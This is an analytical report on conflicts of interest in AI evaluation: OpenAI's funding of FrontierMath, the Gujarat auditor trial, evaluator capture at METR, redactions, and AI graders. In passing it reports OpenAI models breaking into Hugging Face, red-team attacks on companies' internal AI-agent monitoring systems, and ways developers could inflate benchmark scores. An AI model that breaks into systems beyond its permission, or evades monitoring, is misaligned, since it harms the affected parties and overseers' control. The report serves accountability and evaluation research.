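Policy advice is hard to check, even for experts. If a government follows a model's recommendation to raise a tax, it can't observe what would have happened without the increase. Economists can estimate this by comparing similar regions, but the estimate depends on which regions they consider similar. Even a perfectly formal recommendation would leave open what the policy should achieve, and economists have no special authority to decide that.

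## Who pays the experts, and does payment change their verdicts?

When no program can check an expert's verdict, readers need a reason to trust the expert, and they may hesitate if the model's developer paid the fee. A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge fairly but stand to gain from a particular verdict. A chemist who owns shares in a developer and rates its model as harmless has a conflict of interest even if the chemist is honest and the rating is correct.

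### Who stands to gain

Developers write some of the tests their own models take. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that OpenAI's own model came first on a test OpenAI designed. GPT-5.2 may have been the best model at science, but a developer chooses which skills its test covers and knows what its models are good at. Alibaba had a similar conflict of interest when it corrected Humanity's Last Exam, though the changes did not seem to favour its own models.

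Data-labour firms have the opposite interest, because a benchmark on which models do badly helps advertise the training material they sell. Mercor's map of occupations and Esposito and Zhang's paper for micro1 raise the same concern.

Experts may work for several developers, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from saying so. Mercor's contractors don't know which developer they work for, so they can hardly favour it, but they also can't declare a conflict of interest if someone later hires them to grade its models.

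Some evaluators own shares. Epoch AI's *Funders* discloses that the group invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. Hopes of a job with a developer are harder to declare, and their effect is harder to predict. A red-teamer with such hopes might play down a model's dangers or try to impress the company by finding more of them.

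### FrontierMath

Hard benchmarks can now cost millions of dollars, as the host of Epoch AI's podcast remarked, and AI developers are an obvious source of that money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the group approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics problems and owns them.

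Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. It had asked OpenAI for permission to reveal the funding, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before 20 December, when it announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. About seven hours before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or could see most of the solutions.

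OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark became public in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on the benchmark. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against leaks, such as not emailing one another about the problems. The contractor believed that most of them expected Epoch AI to keep the questions and answers private and to run the test itself.

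Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in reply. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI conceded in its formal statement that it could have told every contributor an AI company was involved, so it was responsible for that omission. Had they known, some contributors might have refused to take part, or asked for more money than they would from a non-profit.

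Mathematicians who didn't know OpenAI was involved can't have slanted their problems in its favour. The risk was in what OpenAI could do with the problems afterwards, and Epoch AI had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train models on them. Epoch AI's staff gave different accounts of the main safeguard, a held-out set. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while the lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it. The formal statement then described a nearly finished set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

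Epoch AI confirmed the funding, the ownership, the access and the late disclosure. Critics suspected that OpenAI had also used the problems to improve o3, but they did not show that it had. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the data had guided the model's development "at all". Glazer thought the score was legitimate but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to explain exactly what it had done with its access.

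A promise not to train on the problems would have left other uses open. Developers build many versions of a model and keep those that test best. Suppose that 20 versions can each solve 25% of 290 problems. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the best of the 20 would typically score almost 30%. A developer that reported this score would overstate the model's ability by nearly 5 points without having trained on any of the problems. Participants in the forum discussion were more worried about research. A company with its own copy of a hard test can run many small experimental models on it to find out which ideas work. It would learn much less by sending each finished model to an outside tester.

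The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had used a version with more computing power to get its 25%, and had also published a lower figure that agreed with Epoch AI's result. The tests differed in other ways, including the software around the model and the set of problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains. The gap is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but anyone who relied on the 25% would have expected more than twice the score the released model got.

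### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

The held-out problems allow a more direct test. If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions, they should do better on problems whose solutions the company had. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. The table also includes an earlier model's results, taken from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

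| Model and tier | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in the first row, and neither of the differences for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. But 53 held-out problems are enough to detect only a large effect. The 10-point difference in Tiers 1 to 3 is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

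The Tier 4 results run in the opposite direction, probably because the held-out problems there are easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved five of the 20 held-out problems and only three of the other 28. This difference in difficulty could hide an advantage from having the solutions. Models from other developers would provide a useful comparison because they have seen neither group. If a rival's model scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems than on the others, and OpenAI's scored only 20 points higher, the 10-point difference would suggest that access had helped.

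The economist Paul Romer doubted that the held-out set was worth much. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would have the questions and could pay other mathematicians, or even the people who wrote the questions, to solve them. He had no evidence that OpenAI had done so. His objection still applies to Tiers 1 to 3, but not to the 20 problems in Tier 4 that OpenAI never received.

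Those 20 held-out problems also help in judging the latest scores. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems when it revised the benchmark in June 2026, so at least 13 of the held-out ones remain. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 41 private problems left in Tier 4, which means it missed one and solved at least 12 of the held-out ones. If Epoch AI kept those secret, the model can't have got their answers from OpenAI's copy. We can infer little about o3 from this, because OpenAI tested it before the held-out set was ready.

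### What changed after the dispute

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to tell the public as well. Its benchmark pages now carry a notice that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes the notice when it republishes the scores.

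OpenAI remains involved with Epoch AI, whose list of clients and partners includes the company for two projects in 2026, a "FrontierMath Data Audit" and a verifier for a newer benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June revision dealt with errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

Correcting a test can create a new conflict of interest, because reviewers who begin with the questions that one company's models got wrong will mostly find errors that cost that company points. For example, Epoch AI found two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and the five scores it listed as too low all belonged to OpenAI's models. Those models deserved the credit, but to treat every developer equally, reviewers have to check all the questions, including those where no model's answer suggested an error.

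Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the newer benchmark, which consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. A computer checks proposed solutions. A funder can't see the answers in advance because nobody has them, and a correct solution is a real advance however the model found it. But a developer with its own copy of the checking program could let its model make far more attempts than a rival's, so the scores might not compare companies fairly.

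### When the same experts write the training material

An expert who writes test questions one month may write training questions in the same field the next. Confidentiality agreements can stop that person from copying a question, but not from having the same ideas. A mathematician with a favourite trick will probably build several problems around it. If one goes into a test and another into a developer's training data, the model can be trained on the trick before it is tested. Software that searches the training data for the wording of test questions would miss this overlap, because the two problems are worded differently.

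When few experts are available, the same people are much more likely to write both a test and a developer's training material. Suppose ten people can write hard questions in some subfield, and three of them have written for a test. A developer that hires four of the ten at random to write training material has an 83% chance of hiring at least one of the test's authors. If 1,000 people were qualified, the chance would be about 1%.

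Question writers also pass on habits to the models trained on their problems. FrontierMath problems need answers that a program can check, often a single whole number, so a writer has to turn research into a calculation. Jay Pantone, who contributed two problems, noted that OpenAI's models had solved both correctly but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A model trained on many such problems could get better at finding shortcuts but not at proving things.

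Held-out questions are a poor defence against this kind of leak, because the same people usually write them. A model that has learned an author's habits will do well on all of that author's questions, including the secret ones. Organisers could instead compare the model's scores on questions by writers who have done training work and by writers who never have, though in the smallest fields there may be no one in the second group.

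Developers rarely reveal who writes their training data, so it is hard to know how often such leaks happen. Organisers can at least ask contributors whether they have done training work in the same field. Contributors could answer without naming a client, if their contracts allow it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this shows whether payment changes what evaluators report. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories had needed a yearly audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator,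 the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The trial included 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the other half were subject to four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
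- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of factories broke the law on airborne particles, but standard audits caught only 7%. The four changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

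Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Penalties probably explain this pattern, since an honest report put the dirtiest factories at the most risk. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was just above it.

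Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid a higher fee without checks can keep the extra money, and a randomly assigned auditor will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work.

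### How much of this applies to AI?

The trial's most useful lesson for AI, drawn from the firms that worked under both systems, is probably that an organiser who wants better verdicts may achieve more by changing who chooses and pays the experts than by looking for more honest ones. Fees also have to cover the work. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had evidently never taken the readings. The data workers who turned to chatbots when their time limits shrank were under similar pressure.

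The repeat checks are harder to copy. A large difference between two pollution readings suggests that one is wrong, but two panels of psychiatrists or virologists may disagree for honest reasons. A bonus for matching the second panel would encourage experts to guess what others will say. Accuracy bonuses make more sense where organisers know the right answer, for example when they have planted a fault in the work.

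There were also 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. Suppose instead that only ten chemists can judge a certain kind of weapons plan, and that six of them have worked for the developer. A random panel of three would include at least one of those six 97% of the time, and excluding all six would leave the organiser with four chemists to choose from.

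The regulator in Gujarat could close a factory, but an AI developer often decides for itself how to respond to an expert's verdict, so more honest reports might change little. The trial also dealt mostly with plain misreporting, so it offers less guidance on an expert who tries to be fair but is a little gentler with a company that has treated them well.

### Which remedies are worth adopting?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Epoch AI has adopted it. It lets contributors refuse to take part and gives readers a reason to be careful, but readers still don't know how far to adjust a score. For example, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 Thinking's 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3 as a new record, and a reader who knows that OpenAI paid for the test can't tell whether the fair figure is 40% or 35%.

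Held-out problems can show whether access to the rest of the benchmark gives the funder's model an advantage, if there are enough of them and the funder sees neither the problems nor their solutions. With 53 held-out problems and 237 others, the comparison would usually fail to detect an advantage of less than about 20 points. Splitting the 290 problems evenly would lower that threshold only to about 16 points.

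In a pooled system, developers pay into a common fund, and someone else chooses and pays the experts. Having experts grade four models a year on 220 professional tasks costs about $264,000, so five developers would pay about $1.32 million between them. Agreeing on who runs the fund would be harder than raising the money, since the developers paying for it might all prefer lenient tests.

Philanthropy is an alternative to pooled funding. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which makes it less dependent on any one developer's fee. But Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the donations whose size Epoch AI lists, so the group now depends heavily on one donor.

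Random assignment suits large professions. An organiser with a list of 500 vetted lawyers could draw three at random for each task and give the developer no say. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015 (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*) and also adopted a fee set in advance (3ie, 2019). Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor first has to learn a client's business, and these would also make sense for experts who need weeks to get to know a model.

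Repeat checks are affordable in AI too. Having three new experts regrade a random fifth of the 220 tasks would add $13,200 to the bill. These experts should have no ties to the developer and should not see the first group's verdicts. A few differences between the groups would mean little, but if the developer's chosen experts consistently graded its model more generously, organisers could measure the bias.

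## Can AI companies capture the organisations that evaluate them?

A company can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no money from AI companies, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. This dependence may lead to what economists and political scientists call capture, in which an evaluator drifts towards serving the company's interests even if nobody on its staff means to.

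The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly obtain regulation that benefits them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* asks for more proof than critics who allege capture usually offer. A critic has to show what the public interest required, that the regulator's decisions moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry acted to cause this shift. Without this evidence, the regulator may simply have found the industry's arguments convincing.

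Unlike regulators, most AI evaluators can't fine a company or stop a release, so a company that captured one would gain a reassuring report to show customers, legislators and its own staff.

### Dependence on access

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He sees short testing windows and restricted connections to the models as results of this dependence. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, lists companies' willingness to give access among the factors that would determine whether METR could audit them.

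A company can capture an evaluator without threatening it. Suppose an evaluator expects to assess ten more of a company's models and believes that a harsh report would raise its chance of permanently losing access by 20 percentage points. If it published the report, it would lose two of the ten assessments on average. Its staff might honestly conclude that the public would be better off if they softened a sentence now and did two more assessments later.

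A company can also end up with mostly lenient evaluators without any evaluator changing their behaviour. Suppose it works with five strict evaluators and five lenient ones, and each year drops 30% of the strict ones. After three years, fewer than two strict evaluators remain (5 × 0.7³ = 1.7), so about three-quarters of the group is lenient.

Drafts that became milder before publication would be evidence of softening. To detect selection, an outsider would need to know which evaluators lost access and what they had published before losing it, but companies rarely announce that they have stopped working with an evaluator.

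Money matters less here than access to unreleased models. METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so accepting them compromises independence almost as much as accepting cash. METR could probably manage without the free tokens, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donations can't give it access to unreleased models.

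### Control over publication

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. Anthropic set out its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the main terms. OpenAI made agreements with METR and Apollo Research, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

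| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, with company equipment and workspace | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators publish independently |
| Redaction | Predefined categories of sensitive information | Confidential information |

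OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. The evaluator may refuse, but it has a reason to agree if it wants access to the next model. Delays matter because models change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and its successor in November, so a report on Mythos 5.1 delayed by two months would have come out at about the same time as the successor.

Anthropic's right to redact is meant to be narrow, but Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it can redact. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

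Redactions used to matter less. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been removed from the public version: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. The four companies in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR again stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

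By November this had changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment began in August, so its terms may differ from those for the six embedded staff.

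*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but some of the evidence it used to weigh other explanations is secret, so readers couldn't check its conclusion.

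Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to make faster progress. This is a serious reason, since METR worries about the same acceleration. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting almost any embarrassing detail about how it trains its models, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects sensitive information or hides something embarrassing.

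An evaluator that sees unreleased models and training data learns much more than one that tests a finished model through an ordinary connection, but it can publish a smaller share of what it learns because the company needs to keep more of it secret. This trade-off may be unavoidable. A second group could check whether a company uses redaction to make itself look better by reading the full text in confidence and counting how often the redacted passages were unfavourable.

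### Moving between evaluators and developers

People with the skills to evaluate frontier models often come from the companies that build them. METR (2025) reported that Tom Cunningham had joined its staff from OpenAI. A former OpenAI employee knows where problems tend to arise and which charts can be falsely reassuring. But they may also have friends at the company or hope to return.

Research on other fields is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that enforcement lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases at least as hard as the others. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning cases, while an examiner has less to gain from rejecting a firm's patent applications.

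AI red-teamers may be closer to the lawyers, because finding a serious flaw is good evidence of skill, but nobody has enough data to tell. According to Gyges, METR tells reporters that it has about 35 employees. Even if five of them joined developers next year, their past work would hardly be enough to show a pattern. METR also published its acceleration assessment under the organisation's name, so outsiders can't compare the judgments of individual authors.

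Governments often make officials wait before they can work for a company they have overseen. The same rule would make it harder to recruit AI evaluators. If only ten people can judge some question and a company's laboratory is the best place to work on it, a two-year wait might deter several of them from becoming evaluators.

### Shared outlook

The legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators can adopt an industry's views without bribes or job offers, because they tend to trust people who resemble them or belong to the same social circles. Gyges makes this case against METR, quoting its disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

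Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, which provides most of Epoch AI's disclosed donations, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the research group that METR split off from, and more recently it funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was originally meant for METR but admits there is no proof. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but this rule doesn't exclude money from a foundation whose donors own shares in those companies.

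These ties make a shared outlook likely, but it needn't favour the company. METR's mission rests on the view that people could lose control of advanced AI, and many at Anthropic share it. Someone who thinks both groups exaggerate the danger would expect METR's verdicts to be too alarming. A useful test would be to give the same confidential evidence to METR and to qualified people who doubt the danger, and compare their conclusions.

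Gyges considers "capture" the wrong word because METR was never independent and never had authority over anyone. The point about authority is right, and it makes Anthropic's comparison of the six METR staff to resident bank examiners misleading. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. But even without legal authority, METR could soften its reports for fear of losing access, which would leave the public worse informed whether or not "capture" is the right word.

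### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can matter as much to an evaluator as access to the model, because they know what to ask for. This is why the dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI attracted so much attention.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

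ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter and in posts on X. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

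Nobody outside can tell which account is right. In early October, OpenAI had not said what information changed hands or who received it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). Its later statement was no more specific about the reasons for the dismissals. Both accounts may be partly true. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator could break a rule about confidential documents while doing it, especially if the rule was written with ordinary outsiders in mind. Judging whether the dismissals were fair would require knowing which rule each researcher broke and whether OpenAI had let others do the same.

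At least by Korbak's account, the case shows that contact with an evaluator can become part of a dispute that ends in dismissal, but it doesn't show that METR changed a finding. METR had published its detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, before the dismissals became public. OpenAI also kept working with METR. On 22 October, METR published a study in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. In November, OpenAI included METR among the organisations that would work inside the company.

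The more likely harm is that employees will tell evaluators less. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may now answer an evaluator's question but leave out a relevant fact that the evaluator didn't know to ask about. Companies could reduce that risk by naming the people who may speak freely to evaluators and listing what they may not share.

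### Are government institutes more independent?

A government institute can survive without a company's goodwill, and a legislature can give it the right to inspect models. The two best-known institutes started without that right. When the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. In August 2024, its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release.

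This put the institutes in much the same position as private testers. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the institutes alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside groups that helped check its models. It said assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as final release candidates.

Pay also makes it harder for governments to hire evaluators. In 2025, the British institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for technical specialists, which is generous for the civil service. The cap on ordinary US federal salaries is a little below $200,000. Frontier developers pay more than either, so governments mostly hire people who are willing to earn less to do the work.

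Both institutes have also recruited from the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and then founded the group from which METR split off. The British institute also partners with METR and helps fund it. A government that wants a second opinion on METR's work may therefore get it from people with close ties to METR.

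The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a company that refuses. But the Commission still needs people with the expertise to understand what it gets access to, and its AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

Governments have their own interests too. In 2025, the US Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute and described it as the industry's main point of contact in government. Britain renamed its institute the same year, and at the same time announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Neither step proves that an institute softened a finding, but a government that wants a company's investment has something to lose when its own experts call that company's model dangerous. Governments can also replace an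 institute's leaders. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI, the US institute, would get a new director, Chris Fall.

Employees may be safer talking to a public body than to a private evaluator. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to managers within the company, but it doesn't give the same protection to staff who tell a private evaluator.

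Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose more than a nonprofit would from a dispute with a leading developer.

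Anthropic also plans to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It knows the practical problems better than most legislators do, but it is also the kind of company Stigler had in mind, one that helps write the rules for its own oversight. Legislators could guard against this by requesting a rival proposal from evaluators that have never worked with Anthropic.

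### Have companies captured any evaluators yet?

Evaluators with close ties to Anthropic have publicly criticized it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes to the report. METR then published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix listing the differences.

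METR could make another criticism only because it had seen the confidential version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as large but less than twofold. In the confidential version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

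Close access also let METR find weaknesses that outsiders couldn't have looked for. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The later exercise at OpenAI revealed more.

A critical report is stronger evidence of an evaluator's independence if a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish it. If an independent evaluator published serious criticism in 80% of its reports and a captured one in 40%, each critical report would double the odds that the evaluator is independent, and three would turn even odds into 8 to 1. But a company has little reason to suppress a flaw that it can fix, and a captured evaluator that never found fault would soon be useless to it. If captured and independent evaluators report fixable flaws equally often, those reports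 don't change the odds.

METR's objection to Anthropic's argument is better evidence, because METR told the public that the company hadn't justified a claim about its own safety. An evaluator's conclusion that a company should hold back a profitable model would be even stronger evidence. If the evaluator kept its access afterwards, Chan's worry would look much weaker.

The risk that AI companies will capture their evaluators is well documented, but actual capture is not. Companies decide who sees unreleased models, and Anthropic has removed evidence that METR considered important. Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require proof that this shifted an evaluator's conclusions in the company's favour. There is no public evidence of that for METR, though secrecy would hide any that existed. Evaluators could make such evidence easier to find by recording their conclusions with a third party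 before the company sees a draft, so that others could compare them with the published version.

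## Can AI graders and wider panels stretch scarce expertise?

Even an independent evaluator can't ask specialists to read every answer. Many benchmarks therefore use AI models to grade other models' answers and reserve the experts for writing standards and checking results.

### How to build an AI grader

The simplest AI grader is an ordinary model that receives an answer and a rubric written by experts, then marks each criterion as met or not met. HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, uses GPT-4.1 this way. A developer can also train a model to imitate experts, as OpenAI did for GDPval, its test of professional work. That grader, based on GPT-5, compares two pieces of work and picks the better one.

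Goldfarb and colleagues describe a longer procedure. Senior experts judge real model outputs and explain their reasoning, and staff turn the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of answers without seeing one another's labels, and a senior expert settles disagreements. If experts keep disagreeing about a standard, staff rewrite it. Engineers then adjust the AI grader until its labels stop getting closer to the experts', and test it on answers they set aside.

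The first test used AI answers about the news. Two experts sorted about 150 cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Measured against the experts' final labels, the AI grader had an F1 of 0.81. F1 combines the share of the grader's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The grader's F1 was 0.86 for judging whether 159 answers were neutral.

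Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to design graders for source quality without expert help. The first three rows of the table measure agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect, and the last row gives the average error on a 100-point scale.

| Task | Claude with expert standards | Claude alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources by quality | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
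| Spotting bad sources | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by sourcing | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on whole answers | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Forum AI, the authors' company, benefits from a wide gap between the expert-guided grader and the unaided agents. These agents saw none of the experts' labels, had only one round of revision, and had to guess what the experts counted as a bad source. The experts' definitions were clearly useful, but a third agent with a one-page list of them might have closed much of the gap without the hundreds of hours of interviews. Even the expert-guided grader was only modestly good at ranking whole answers.

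### Why matching the experts isn't enough

OpenAI's AI grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random verdicts would give about 56% agreement, so the grader was only about 10 points better than chance, compared with about 15 for the experts.

Raw agreement can make even a grader that reads nothing look competent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that on one set of chatbot replies, giving fixed scores regardless of the reply matched the human labels 60% of the time, more often than any of the three general-purpose models tested as graders.

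The GDPval grader agreed less with experts when judging capable OpenAI models than when judging other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, connect this to earlier evidence that models rate their own responses more highly. Lower agreement alone doesn't prove favouritism, because a grader that scored OpenAI's models too low would also agree less with experts. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often the grader chose the model's work when experts chose the human's, and how often the reverse happened. The grader also can't grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that need internet access. In their 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best model wins or ties about 74% of comparisons with professionals, but they still describe the grader as "experimental".

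On HealthBench, two AI graders agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. Physicians had a macro F1 of 0.672, while OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1 and *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for Google's Gemma-4-31B.

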